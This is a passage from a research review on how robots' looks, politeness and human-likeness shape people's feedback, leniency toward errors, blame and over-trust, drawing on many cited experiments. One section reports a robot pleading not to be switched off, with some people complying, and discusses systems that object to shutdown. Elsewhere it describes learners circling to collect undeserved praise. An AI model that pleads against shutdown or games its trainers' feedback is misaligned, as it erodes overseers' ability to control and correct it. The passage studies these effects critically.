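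Students also guessed how often they had praised each partner, and they underestimated their praise more for AIBO than for the human. Bartneck and colleagues took this to mean that students were unaware of favouring the robot dog. That may be right, but people's guesses are often too close to the middle of the range, which would make them underestimate praise for whichever partner had received more of it. Only five of the 25 students believed they had really played with a robot.

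### Thanks for the humanoid, a pat for the dog

Appearance may affect the form of feedback more clearly than its amount. In *Users' Interaction with a Pet-Robot and a Humanoid*, Austermann, Yamada and colleagues (2010) asked 16 employees of Honda's research institute in Japan to teach a robot the names of objects and simple household commands. Ten taught a humanoid 1.3 metres tall, and six taught a robot dog about the size of a cat. Each session lasted about 45 minutes.

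The two robots couldn't perform the same physical tasks, so the researchers showed the household on a screen. Each robot stood in front of the screen, speaking and gesturing, while a hand or paw icon moved the objects. Both robots used the same synthetic speech, made similar gestures and appeared to learn at the same rate. They were better matched than the partners in the Bartneck experiments, who differed in what people believed about their abilities as well as in their looks.

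Five of the six people who taught the dog rewarded it by touching it, compared with one of the ten who taught the humanoid. Even in such small groups, chance would seldom produce so large a gap (p = 0.008 on Fisher's exact test). The words people used also differed:

| Type of spoken feedback | Humanoid | Robot dog |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, such as "thank you" | 53% | 25% |
| Comment on performance, such as "well done" | 38% | 70% |
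| Explanation, such as "that is not a toy car, it is a ball" | 11% | 4% |

The differences in personal remarks and comments on performance were statistically significant, but the difference in explanations was not. People's commands hardly changed, averaging 3.75 words for the humanoid and 3.72 for the dog. Their politeness depended more on their own habits than on the robot. Austermann and colleagues suggest that the commands might have differed more if the dog had barked instead of speaking. *Does the appearance of a robot affect users' ways of giving Commands* (2010), the better-known account of this comparison, concludes that people rely on appearance "to some degree" when deciding how to treat a robot.

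These results do not show that people were kinder to either robot. "Thank you" and "well done" both tell a learner that it got something right, so a program has to treat them as the same signal. If a robot dog's software registers only words, it will miss the pats and rate its trainer as less pleased than the humanoid's. Explanations matter more, because "it is a ball" gives the learner the right answer, whereas "wrong" only marks an error. If people do explain more to humanoids, a humanoid would learn faster from the same number of corrections, but this experiment was too small to establish whether they do.

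Spoken feedback to the humanoid also became more personal during the session. In the first five minutes of teaching commands, 35% of it was personal, compared with 53% over the whole session, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = .091). The researchers think people may have come to see the humanoid as a more intelligent partner as it improved. If so, a short experiment could underestimate how much appearance matters, because people need time to respond to the robot as a character.

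### The same arm with a cuter face

Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) tested this question most directly in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*. They mounted a tablet on a one-armed robot and displayed one of two faces, each just a pair of eyes. The cute face had large eyes placed low, which left a big forehead like a baby's. The control face had eyes of the same shape and colour, but they were smaller and placed higher.

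Fourteen people judged the robot with both faces. For each face, they watched four recordings of the arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in a goal area, two successful and two clear failures. They pressed "p" for positive feedback or "n" for negative as often as they liked. The researchers said they would use the feedback later, so nobody expected the robot to improve during the session. This removed one ordinary reason for praising a poor attempt, to reward progress.

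As intended, people rated the cute face cuter than the control face (4.0 versus 2.79 out of 5, p < .01). They also gave the cute robot more positive presses for every negative one, averaging 2.65 compared with 1.71 for the control, but this difference was not statistically significant (one-tailed p = .061). A one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .12. The true difference in the ratios could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 2.2.

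The paper is inconsistent about this result. In the discussion, the researchers write that they cannot confidently claim support for their hypothesis, but in the conclusion they write that cuteness "does have a statistical impact" on feedback. The statement in the discussion is right. A ratio is also unstable with so few people, because someone who presses "n" only once or twice can have a very high ratio and raise the group's average.

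People also gave a higher overall rating to whichever robot they saw first. The robot's gripper stopped working on the second day and worked again only for the last three participants. Those who saw the broken gripper liked the robot less, although Eggers and colleagues report that these participants' feedback followed a similar pattern.

The ratio also combines successes with failures, so it cannot separate leniency from a loss of sensitivity. A larger study with the same design could measure them separately, because the recordings included equal numbers of successes and failures.

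Even so, a difference of this size could matter to a robot that plans ahead. A ratio of 1.71 means an average of about +0.26 per press, and a ratio of 2.65 means about +0.45. Suppose a robot gets one press of average feedback for each step around a loop. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling forever is worth 2.6 with the control face and 4.5 with the cute one. The fully praised three-step path from the earlier example is worth 2.71, so the robot with the control face would narrowly prefer to reach the goal, while the one with the cute face would circle. Real trainers would probably notice the circling and start punishing it, as many of those in the maze experiment did. The people in the cuteness study could not do this because they were watching recordings.

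No larger experiment on appearance and trainers' feedback seems to have followed the pilot by late 2026. If the true effect were as large as the pilot's estimate, a study of roughly 40 people would have a good chance of detecting it. That is a modest sample, and the experiment requires only recordings, two faces and a keyboard.

### Correcting for too much praise

Eggers and colleagues also proposed a remedy called stochastic TAMER. The program keeps a score for each trainer and lowers it when the trainer praises an action that is poor by the task's true reward. If the score falls below a threshold, the program randomly turns some of the trainer's praise into punishment, and does so more often if the trainer keeps praising poor actions.

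The researchers compared Stochastic TAMER with ordinary TAMER in Wumpus World, a simple grid game with holes, a monster and a treasure. When two thirds of the feedback was positive, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18. Stochastic TAMER did better, but its score hadn't risen above zero after ten rounds. When half the feedback was positive, Stochastic TAMER's score rose above zero by the sixth round. The two programs did equally well when the feedback was correct.

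The remedy's basic weakness is that it requires the true reward for each action. A programmer can supply this in a grid game, but people teach robots by hand mainly when nobody has written down such a reward. A robot that had the reward could learn from it directly, without having to guess which praise to ignore.

Randomly turning praise into punishment is also imprecise, because it weakens deserved and undeserved praise equally. If the program flips 30% of the praise, the average value of a positive press falls from 1 to 0.4. At 50% it falls to zero, and the trainer's praise no longer carries any information. Random flipping can break a habit the robot learned from undeserved praise, but it doesn't identify which actions were wrong.

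The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. Eggers and colleagues say their program breaks the robot out of positive circuits, loops it repeats to collect praise. But TAMER chooses actions by their immediate reward alone, so it doesn't add up the praise from repeated laps. The robot can still get stuck if trainers praise the wrong moves in neighbouring squares, such as a step right in one and a step left in the next. Random punishment would help by making the robot try something else.

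### Eyes that show what a robot has learned

A robot's eye movements can also make people better teachers, if the movements show what the robot has learned or is about to do. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes work by Thomaz and Breazeal in which a learning agent looked towards the object it planned to use next. People then gave it more informative rewards, and it learned faster. The gaze gave them time to respond to a mistake before it happened.

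Other signals from an agent can also affect the feedback people give. Li, Hung and colleagues, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, studied how a TAMER agent's behaviour outside its task could draw more and better feedback from trainers. Knox and Stone mention related work in which the agent displayed either its confidence in an action or a summary of its past performance. Both displays changed how much feedback people gave and how well the agent learned.

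Huang and colleagues tested the idea with people who taught by demonstration instead of praise. These teachers showed a learner which of three bins each object belonged in. Objects in an inner ring went into the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring went into the bin of the same shape. Before each demonstration finished, the learner indicated which bin it expected the teacher to choose.

In an online version with 87 people, an on-screen character moved towards its chosen bin and stated its guess. These guesses helped most when the learner started with a strong but mistaken belief that everything belonged in the nearest bin. Teachers could see the mistake, so they demonstrated more objects from the outer ring and the learner performed better. When the learner had no such bias, the guesses did not improve its performance, but they gave teachers a more accurate idea of what it had learned.

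The researchers then used a real robot, which turned its head towards the bin it predicted. They didn't explain the gaze to the 17 students who taught it. Nine worked out that the gaze was related to what the robot believed about the sorting rule, and their robot learned better with the gaze than without it (p = .01). The other eight thought the robot was looking at the object's original position or nodding to show that it understood, and the gaze did not improve their robot's learning.

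This is weaker evidence than the online study. Everyone taught without gaze first and with it second, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The nine who understood the gaze may also have been more attentive teachers. Still, the result suggests that a robot's eyes improve teaching by giving people information, so a face that merely looks attentive probably would not have the same benefit.

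A robot's appearance may even mislead the people teaching it. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and prompt responses made it seem to be adapting. Teachers exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing to suit it, and some came to believe their teaching was working. The review did not compare different faces or bodies, but it does identify a risk for robots with expressive eyes. If the eyes follow a script, a teacher may stop correcting a mistake because the robot seems to have understood, even though its program hasn't changed.

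## Are people more lenient when a likeable or human-like machine makes a mistake?

The machines in the politeness experiments gave people little to complain about, so those studies could hardly show whether people are more lenient when an appealing machine does bad work. Researchers who study service robots and chatbots have tested this more directly by making the machine fail, and they have tested two opposing predictions.

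One prediction is that people forgive a machine that seems to have feelings. Another is that a human-like machine raises people's expectations and they punish it for disappointing them. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) explains the second prediction. People credit a human-like machine with agency, the capacity to plan and act, so they expect more of it and hold it responsible when it fails. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could more human AI undermine trust* adds that failure by an AI that seems to have agency feels more like a betrayal.

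Each prediction could be true of a different kind of machine. Psychologists distinguish agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel. Forgiveness is supposed to depend on how much experience people perceive in a machine, and punishment on how much agency they perceive. A machine's design can suggest one capacity more strongly than the other.

To tell whether people are forgiving a charming machine, researchers need ratings of both it and a plain machine after success and after failure. Forgiveness means that failure lowers the charming machine's rating less than the plain one's, and punishment means that failure lowers it more. Ratings after failure alone can't show either, because people may rate the charming machine higher by the same amount when both machines succeed.

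### Hotel robots and cute assistants

The best-known evidence for forgiveness comes from *Robots at work* (Yam, Bigman and colleagues, 2021). Its field study, in the world's first hotel staffed by robots, found that guests who saw the robots as more human-like were generally more satisfied. Perceived experience, meaning how much guests thought the robots could feel, explained this link, but perceived agency did not. Service failures also reduced satisfaction less among guests who thought the robots could feel, as we would expect if those guests were more forgiving. A laboratory experiment with a service robot found the same pattern.

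A weakness of the hotel study is that guests decided for themselves how much feeling to attribute to the robots. A good mood might lead a guest both to attribute feelings to a robot and to forgive a lost booking. This makes the laboratory experiment important, although a single replication by the same team is modest support.

Cuteness may work in a similar way. *Does a cute artificial intelligence assistant soften the blow?* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports seven experiments that varied an assistant's appearance, voice or style of language. Customers tolerated failures better when the assistant was cute. The paper attributes this to the tenderness customers felt towards the assistant and to a change in how well they expected it to perform. The effect depended on how serious the failure was and how rushed the customers were.

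Customers may forgive a cute machine's mistake because they feel tenderness towards it. Another explanation is that, if cuteness lowers their expectations, they may tolerate the mistake because it doesn't surprise them. A Futurism report on a Cambridge study of two workplace robots describes something like this. Employees were less disappointed with Misty, a limbless robot 14 inches tall, than with QT, a humanoid nearly three feet tall. The researchers suggested that employees had expected less of Misty.

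People aren't always more lenient toward a machine that appears to have feelings. In one study in her dissertation, Grundke found that people's aversion to a robot came from its seeming incompetence and failure, not from the mental abilities she had given it. It made little difference that a human had caused the robot's weakness by harming it.

### Polite robots that give slightly wrong directions

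Saeki and Ueda (2024), in *Impact of politeness and performance quality of android robots on future interaction*, provide figures for both success and failure. They had 80 people in Japan read 32 short stories about a human or a human-looking robot working in a department store or a hospital. In some, a receptionist gives a customer directions to a leather bag shop. The robot is either polite or casual, and the polite version bows and says it hopes the customer finds a good bag. The customer then either finds the shop or has to sort out a minor problem.

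The table gives the average ratings, out of 7, for the robots in the department store.

| Question about the robot | Success: polite | Success: casual | Minor failure: polite | Minor failure: casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much do you like it? | 5.92 | 4.93 | 4.01 | 3.30 |
| Would you like to interact with it again? | 6.15 | 5.33 | 3.35 | 2.66 |
| How much did it help with the task? | 6.59 | 6.33 | 2.90 | 2.59 |

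In Saeki and Ueda's study, readers liked the polite robot more than the casual one after both successes and failures, but the gap was wider after a success. Liking was 1.91 points lower after a failure than after a success for the polite robot, and 1.63 points lower for the casual robot. Politeness therefore seems to have made readers like the robot more in general, rather than making them more forgiving of failure. Saeki and Ueda analysed successes and failures separately, so they didn't test whether the effect of politeness differed between the two.

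Politeness also had a larger effect on how much readers liked the robot than on how they judged its contribution. When a hospital robot failed, readers rated the polite version's help 3.51 and the casual version's 3.49, but they liked the polite version more (4.15 versus 3.70).

A second experiment, with another 80 people, does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that people were willing to return to a polite robot because they thought it would not fail the next time. Readers rated how likely they were to get a similar result again from a robot that had failed. Their average ratings were between 4.8 and 5.3 out of 7, and politeness made no significant difference. They thought a robot was more likely than a human to fail repeatedly. Politeness slightly lowered their expectations of getting a better result elsewhere, which is a weaker reason for going back.

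The failures were imagined, so readers did not experience the inconvenience of searching a shop for a bag themselves. Every reader also saw both the polite and casual versions of each story, and could easily have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

### Liking a robot because it fails

A mistake can even make a robot more appealing. In *To Err Is Robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) had 45 people answer questions from NAO, a small humanoid robot, and follow its instructions to build things from LEGO. For 21 of them, NAO made eight mistakes, including interrupting an answer, getting stuck repeating the word "yellow", failing to grasp an object and telling people to throw three blocks on the floor.

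People liked the faulty robot more, rating it 4.30 out of 5 compared with 3.93 for the faultless one (p = .044). The difference is about d = 0.6, but the sample was so small that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 1.2. The result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three scales.

Mirnig and colleagues had predicted the result from the pratfall effect, in which a blunder can make a highly competent person more attractive by making them seem more human. But people rated the faulty robot as slightly less human-like than the faultless one (1.97 versus 2.33, not a significant difference). They may simply have found the mistakes funny, since laughter was a typical reaction in the videos.

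The faulty robot's intelligence rating was also no lower (3.33 versus 3.23). This is weak evidence that people were lenient about its performance, because the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate drop and the mistakes were mostly conversational glitches that didn't affect people's own work.

Mistakes in the task itself do affect judgments of competence. Mirnig and colleagues describe an experiment by Ragni and others in which a robot competed against people in reasoning and memory games. When the robot made errors, people rated it as less competent, reliable and intelligent and performed worse themselves, but they enjoyed playing with it more. An evaluation based only on enjoyment would therefore have favored the robot that made errors.

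The same error can move people's liking for a robot and their judgment of its work in opposite directions, so liking is a poor substitute for that judgment. These results don't show that a charming robot gets more forgiveness than a plain one, because the robot looked the same in both conditions.

### Trust that falls more slowly

Another way to measure forgiveness is to let a machine get gradually worse and see how quickly people stop trusting it. *Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) did this in three experiments with advice from a computer, an on-screen character or a human. Trust in the more human-like advisers fell less as the advice got worse, which the researchers call trust resilience. The difference was larger when people were more uncertain, and it largely disappeared when the advisers used human-like behaviour to repair trust after errors. What an adviser did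 after a mistake could therefore matter more than its appearance.

*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024) tried to replicate this result, with less success. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed alone, received a recommendation, rated their trust and then gave a final answer. The recommendations came from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and their accuracy fell from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and then 0%. Trust fell at different rates for different advisers, but the study found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. If the words were divided evenly, each person judged only six words per adviser at each level of accuracy, so the experiment might have missed a small effect. It still weakens the case that a human-like appearance reliably protects trust.

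Trust in one machine can also seem more resilient only because it started lower. If trust in a computer falls from 9 to 4 while trust in a character falls from 7 to 4, trust in the character has fallen less, but people end up trusting both equally.

When trust really is resilient to errors, that resilience helps people only if the errors are temporary. Suppose someone would get half the answers right alone, and the adviser is now always wrong. Following it on one question in ten lowers the person's score to 45%, and following it on four in ten lowers it to 30%. Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with actual reliability, would drop to zero here.

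People's behaviour can also differ from the trust they report. Mirnig and colleagues cite simulations by Robinette and others in which a robot guided people out of a dangerous area. After the robot's first error, people's attitude towards it became much worse, but this did not affect their decision to follow it the next time. An evaluator who rates a machine harshly may therefore still rely on it.

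### Angry customers and a chatbot called Jamie

The strongest evidence that people punish human-like machines for mistakes comes from customer service. Crolic and colleagues first analysed 461,689 conversations with a telephone company's chatbot, which was presented as a cartoon young woman with a name and a profile page. Customers had rated about 7.5% of the conversations. They took how often a customer typed the chatbot's name as a sign that the customer was treating it as human. Among customers who used angry words, those who typed the name more often were less satisfied, but among the rest, use of the name made no significant difference to satisfaction.

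This is indirect evidence because every customer met the same chatbot. Someone might also get angry and repeat its name because the conversation was already going badly. The researchers therefore ran experiments with two versions of a chatbot, one called "the Automated Customer Service Center" and the other called "Jamie", which had a neutral face and used the word "I". Both asked the same questions about a camera and ended by promising that a representative would get in touch.

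In the first experiment, 197 people read a story about receiving a broken camera before a trip. One version added delays and unhelpful phone calls to make them angry. Those who read the angry version gave Jamie, the agent with a name and face, an average of 2.09 stars out of 5 and the automated centre 2.58. Those who read the milder story rated Jamie slightly higher than the centre (3.44 versus 3.16), but this difference was not significant. In a parallel study with a sad story, participants gave Jamie 2.53 stars and the centre 1.90.

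The comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of anger. In a preliminary test, people expected even the milder story to leave them fairly angry (5.46 out of 7, compared with 6.06 for the angry story). The angry story also described a company that had already let the customer down several times, so anger may not be the only reason for the difference.

Another experiment tested whether solving the problem would prevent the penalty for a human-like chatbot. All 365 customers read an angry story. When the chatbot only partly answered their questions, they rated the company 5.06 out of 7 if they had dealt with the automated centre, 4.69 if the chatbot was called Jamie and said "I", and 4.28 if it also had a face. When the chatbot answered everything, ratings did not differ significantly between the versions. The evidence that success removes the penalty is only suggestive, because the test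 of whether the effect differed between the two outcomes fell just short of significance (p = .07).

Crolic and colleagues then measured expectations. Before the chat, people expected more action and help from Jamie than from the centre (5.50 versus 4.94 out of 7). Afterwards, they rated what the two had done about equally (3.88 versus 4.09), so Jamie disappointed them more. Yet only angry customers became less willing to buy the camera from the company (2.73 out of 7 after dealing with Jamie, 3.57 after the centre), so disappointment alone was not enough to make people punish the company. The researchers also found no statistical evidence that expectations influenced angry customers more than calm ones.

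The last experiment tested the role of expectations more directly by changing them. Some of the 302 angry customers read a warning that the chatbot was "just a bot" and that they should not get their hopes too high. With the warning, customers no longer expected more from Jamie than from the less human-like chatbot, and the penalty for being human-like faded. A warning about a system's limits can therefore change how people judge the same work.

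### Who gets the blame

Blame, unlike satisfaction, depends on whether people think the machine could have acted otherwise. Saeki and Ueda cite a study by Leo and Huh in which people held a robot less responsible than a human for the same mistake in a pharmacy or a restaurant. Participants thought the robot had less control over what happened. Furlough and others found that people blamed a robot almost as much as a human if it acted without human control, but less if a human directed it.

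A robot's appearance can also change which decisions people blame it for. *Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) used a moral dilemma in which doing nothing lets four people die and acting sacrifices one person to save them. People blamed a human more for acting and a robot more for doing nothing. This difference appeared when people saw a picture of a mechanical-looking robot but not when they saw a humanoid one, which they judged more like a human. Looking human therefore changed what people thought the robot should have done, rather than simply raising or lowering the blame.

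In a University of Helsinki study, people considered a decision in such a dilemma less ethically sound when a humanoid robot made it than when a human or a traditional-looking robot did, according to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality*. Both studies concern deliberate choices on which people disagree, so they are weak evidence of how people judge a chatbot that gets a sum wrong. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) treats errors and choices separately for this reason. People may judge a human-like machine's errors especially harshly if they mistake them for choices.

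The machine's role seems to affect blame too. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024) states its main result in its title. *When your boss is a robot* (Yam, Goh and colleagues, 2022) found that workers were more spiteful to robot supervisors that seemed more human. Yam, who also led the hotel study, reconciles the results in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology by saying that people see robots that serve them as "friends" and robots that can criticise or replace them as threats.

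### When people forgive and when they punish

Mood is the best-supported explanation for the conflicting results. When Crolic and colleagues changed the customer's story but kept the same two chatbots, the effect of a human-like design reversed. The hotel guests and LEGO builders were mostly not angry when they met their robots, so their leniency is compatible with angry customers' punishment of Jamie.

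The severity of the mistake probably matters, but few researchers have varied it along with the machine's appearance. Lv and colleagues varied both and found that severity limited the benefit of cuteness. Most other studies that found goodwill towards a failing machine used minor or comic mistakes. Mirnig and colleagues describe an online survey by Lee and others in which a service robot's mistake strongly lowered people's ratings of both the robot and the service. It is therefore risky to assume that people would forgive a wrong diagnosis as readily as a minor mistake.

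The effect of expected competence is harder to assess because it can go either way. Jamie's name and face raised expectations and led to disappointment, yet people expected less of the automated centre and gave it no extra credit for its performance. People may also expect different things from human-like and machine-like systems. A systematic review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), describes a study in which warmth built more trust than competence in human-like chatbots, while competence built more trust than warmth in machine-like ones. A human-like chatbot may therefore damage trust less by being wrong but kind than by being correct but cold.

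Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured. Presentation had its largest effects on liking, satisfaction and willingness to return or buy. It had little effect when people judged what the machine had done, as with Jamie's efficacy or the hospital robot's help. This suggests that people mostly notice the failure either way, and that presentation changes how leniently they judge the machine for it. But the failures in these experiments were easy to see, so the studies could not have shown whether a machine's charm makes its errors harder to notice.

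An apology may be an exception. Lee and others found that people rated a robot as more competent, liked it more and felt closer to it when it apologised for its mistake. Workplace Insight (2021) describes research in which humanoid robots received most of the criticism for service failures, but people were more likely to forgive them after a sincere apology. A language model can easily produce an apology, but the apology gives the evaluator no evidence about whether the fault will recur.

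There is little evidence from modern chatbots. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (2025) cites a study in which a human-like design made a chatbot seem more honest and made customers more willing to forgive it. It also notes that few researchers have studied whether this applies to AI health consultations, where errors can be much more serious. Jamie worked from a fixed script with drop-down menus, whereas a present-day chatbot could have soothed an angry customer or solved the problem outright. Customers would also expect more today, so it is hard to predict whether they would punish such a chatbot more or less.

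### Switching off a robot that objects

Leniency matters more when people are deciding whether to switch a machine off. *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which people played a guessing game with a cat-like robot and were then asked to turn it off with a dial. The robot had given either good or bad advice, in an agreeable or a disagreeable manner. People hesitated about three times as long before turning off the agreeable robot that gave good advice as they did with the disagreeable one that gave bad advice. These robots differed in both advice and manner, so the comparison doesn't show that charm alone caused the delay, especially since people have good reason to hesitate before turning off a useful machine.

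Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested how people respond when a robot objects to being switched off. After a short interaction with the robot NAO, people could turn it off. TechRadar's *Could you be emotionally blackmailed by a cute robot* reports that 89 people took part, and that for 43 of them NAO begged to stay on and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, and the other 30 took twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no objection. With a group of this size, the true share who would leave it on could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 45%.

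Pity is only one possible explanation for the delay. People hesitated longest when NAO had behaved like a machine and then suddenly pleaded with them. If affection were the main cause, the friendlier version should have produced the longest delay. The researchers suggest that the emotional plea clashed with people's impression of the robot. Surprised people may also stop to work out whether the plea is part of the experiment.

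These studies show that a few words from a small robot can stop some people from switching it off. They do not show how often a professional operator would leave a machine on for the same reason. Leaving NAO on did no harm, and nobody in the laboratory was responsible for the consequences. The robot had not malfunctioned, so people who left it on had not made a mistake. An operator would normally have training and a procedure for when to stop the machine.

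On the other hand, an operator might work with the same system for months, while these participants had known their robot for only a few minutes. Familiarity could make a plea less surprising, or create the kind of attachment that leads people to protest when a company retires a chatbot. The system's objection might also contain useful information. If a system that controls a chemical plant warns that stopping now will leave a valve open, pausing to check is good practice.

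An operator's delay in stopping a machine also has different consequences from a refusal to stop it. A few extra seconds matter if a robot arm is about to hit someone, but hardly at all if a software agent is slowly filling a database with errors, while refusal matters in both cases. A useful experiment would put trained operators in a simulator with a system that sometimes develops a dangerous fault and sometimes works normally. It would vary whether the system objects to being stopped. Researchers could then count the faulty systems that operators left running and the sound ones they stopped, to separate a general reluctance to use the switch from a failure to recognise when it was needed.

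## Do a body, a face and a voice raise trust beyond what performance warrants?

People also have to decide how far to trust a machine before it makes a mistake, for instance when choosing whether to check its answer or follow it down a corridor. Researchers usually measure either reported trust, by asking people how much they trust the machine, or reliance, by recording whether people take its advice, hand over control or stop watching it.

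Neither measure can show by itself that people trust a machine too much, because the same increase in reliance can make some people more accurate and others less accurate. Suppose a robot answers 70% of questions correctly, and a friendly face leads people to accept its answer on 80% of questions instead of 50%. If they choose those questions at random, people who would get 50% right on their own improve from 60% correct to 66%, while people who would get 90% right on their own fall from 80% to 74%.

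Over-trust is reliance beyond what a machine's performance justifies, so researchers can find it only by comparing reliance with performance. Trust is calibrated when the two match. An ideal experiment would give people reliable and unreliable versions of both a plain machine and a human-like one, then record how often they followed each. Most experiments instead keep performance the same and change only the presentation. If trust then differs between the groups, at least one group's trust must be miscalibrated, but the result doesn't show which.

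Questions about trust can also be ambiguous. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes trust that a robot won't injure anyone, trust that it will work as specified, and trust in the intentions of the robot or the people behind it. Someone may be sure that a care robot won't run them over but doubt that it will remind them to take their pills.

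### Pooled results for human-like design

The broadest evidence on robots is a meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021), which pooled 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) reports that the meta-analysis found a medium-sized positive effect of human-like design, both overall and on perceived trust. A medium effect is about d = 0.5, which means the average person who met the human-like robot would report more trust than roughly 69% of those who met the plainer one.

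Roesler and colleagues found that human-like features had no positive effect on perceived safety, empathy or task performance, and that they helped consistently only when the robot had a social role. Higher trust without better performance in pooled data is consistent with over-trust. But different studies measured trust and performance, so the averages can't establish that the same people trusted a robot more and performed no better with it.

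Blut, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision*, pooled 108 samples totaling about 11,000 people dealing with service robots, chatbots and other AI. Human-like design was again associated with greater trust. Its effect on whether customers intended to use a robot depended on the robot's apparent gender and the type of service.

### The same robot in the room and on a screen

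For a robot, being physically present seems to matter more than having a body. Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed experiments that compared robots in the room with the same robots on video and with animated characters. People found robots more persuasive and viewed them more positively when the robots were in the room. They responded no differently to a real robot on a screen than to an animated character. Li counted the direction of the results instead of pooling their sizes, so the survey doesn't show how large the advantage is.

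Being persuaded by a system is closer to relying on it than liking it is. One experiment compared a robot in the room with live video of the same robot. People greeted and cooperated with both, but they were more likely to carry out an unusual request from the robot in the room, and they kept further away from it.

Many recent studies show people videos or pictures of robots, which makes large samples affordable but may lead the studies to underestimate how much influence a real robot has. Haresamudram and colleagues defend the method by citing studies in which video and live experiments gave comparable results. Even so, the two methods may well produce similar ratings but different levels of obedience.

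### A self-driving car called Iris

A name and a voice may change how people react to a machine even when they report little change in trust. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. A third had the same car with a woman's name, Iris, and a recorded human voice delivered nearly the same script.

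After a six-minute drive, people answered eight questions about trust. On a second drive, another car pulled out and hit all but one of them. The researchers treated calmness during the crash as a sign of trust. They measured changes in heart rate and asked 42 students to rate, from videos, how startled each driver looked.

People in the Iris group were calmer than those in the unnamed self-driving car (d = 0.68). Their reported trust was not significantly higher (p = .14), and the difference works out at about d = 0.3. With roughly 33 people in each group, both estimates are too imprecise to show that Iris affected behaviour more than opinion. The paper's main result (d = 0.48) comes from a score that combines reported trust with the two measures of calmness. The discussion nevertheless states that Iris's drivers "reported trusting their vehicle even more".

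Calmness is also an indirect measure of reliance. People who drove the ordinary car were about as calm as those in the unnamed self-driving car, although they were not relying on a machine to drive. A pleasant voice may soothe people without changing what they think of the driving. The closest measure of reliance was the share of time people spent looking away from the road, which was under 3% in both self-driving groups. Iris did not make people noticeably inattentive, although they had little chance to get bored during a few minutes in a laboratory.

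Waytz and colleagues argue that people trusted Iris more because the car seemed to have a mind. They measured this impression by asking how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. These questions are largely about driving competence, so it is unsurprising that the answers correlated with trust in the car.

Iris's drivers also blamed the car and its makers less for the crash (d = 0.44). Since the other driver had clearly caused it, the human-like presentation made this judgment more accurate. The study can't show what would have happened if Iris had driven badly. Epley said in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that a General Motors grant funded the research and that carmakers wanted to know whether people would use such vehicles, which is a question about raising trust rather than about how much trust the car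 deserved.

### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) gave some volunteers a reason to doubt a robot before they had to rely on it. The robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, led each volunteer to a meeting room, but with these volunteers it first entered the wrong room and went round in circles. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

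While each volunteer was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, lit in red, pointing its white arms towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main result followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that two others never left the room and that the researchers removed two more from the study. Only about 13 people had seen the robot fail, so as many as a quarter of people who see it fail could still refuse to follow it.

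Following the robot may have been reasonable. Gizmodo suggests that people may have thought it was sending them away from the fire. A robot that takes a wrong turn on the way to a meeting could still have up-to-date information from the building's alarms.

Another version of the experiment is harder to explain this way. The robot pointed six people towards a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Two squeezed past the furniture into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the marked exit. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again. This version provides the study's clearest sign of over-trust, though from very few people.

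None of this shows that the robot's body caused the over-trust, because every volunteer met a robot. The study had no comparison group guided by something like an illuminated arrow with the same words on it. Some volunteers told the researchers they had followed the robot because of its sign, and the researchers suspect that the robot became an "authority figure" for people who had little time to think. Much of the over-trust may therefore have come from the robot's stated role rather than its body.

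Urgency probably mattered too. Earlier mistakes made no visible difference when there was smoke in the hallway, but Georgia Tech says that people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. In a computer simulation there, where people chose whether to let a robot guide them, reported trust correlated strongly with the decision to use it (0.745).

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which an animated crowd went one way and a robot directed people another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions. A true explanation is useful evidence, but a robot with a faulty map can explain its route just as fluently.

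### Obeying a robot that people rate badly

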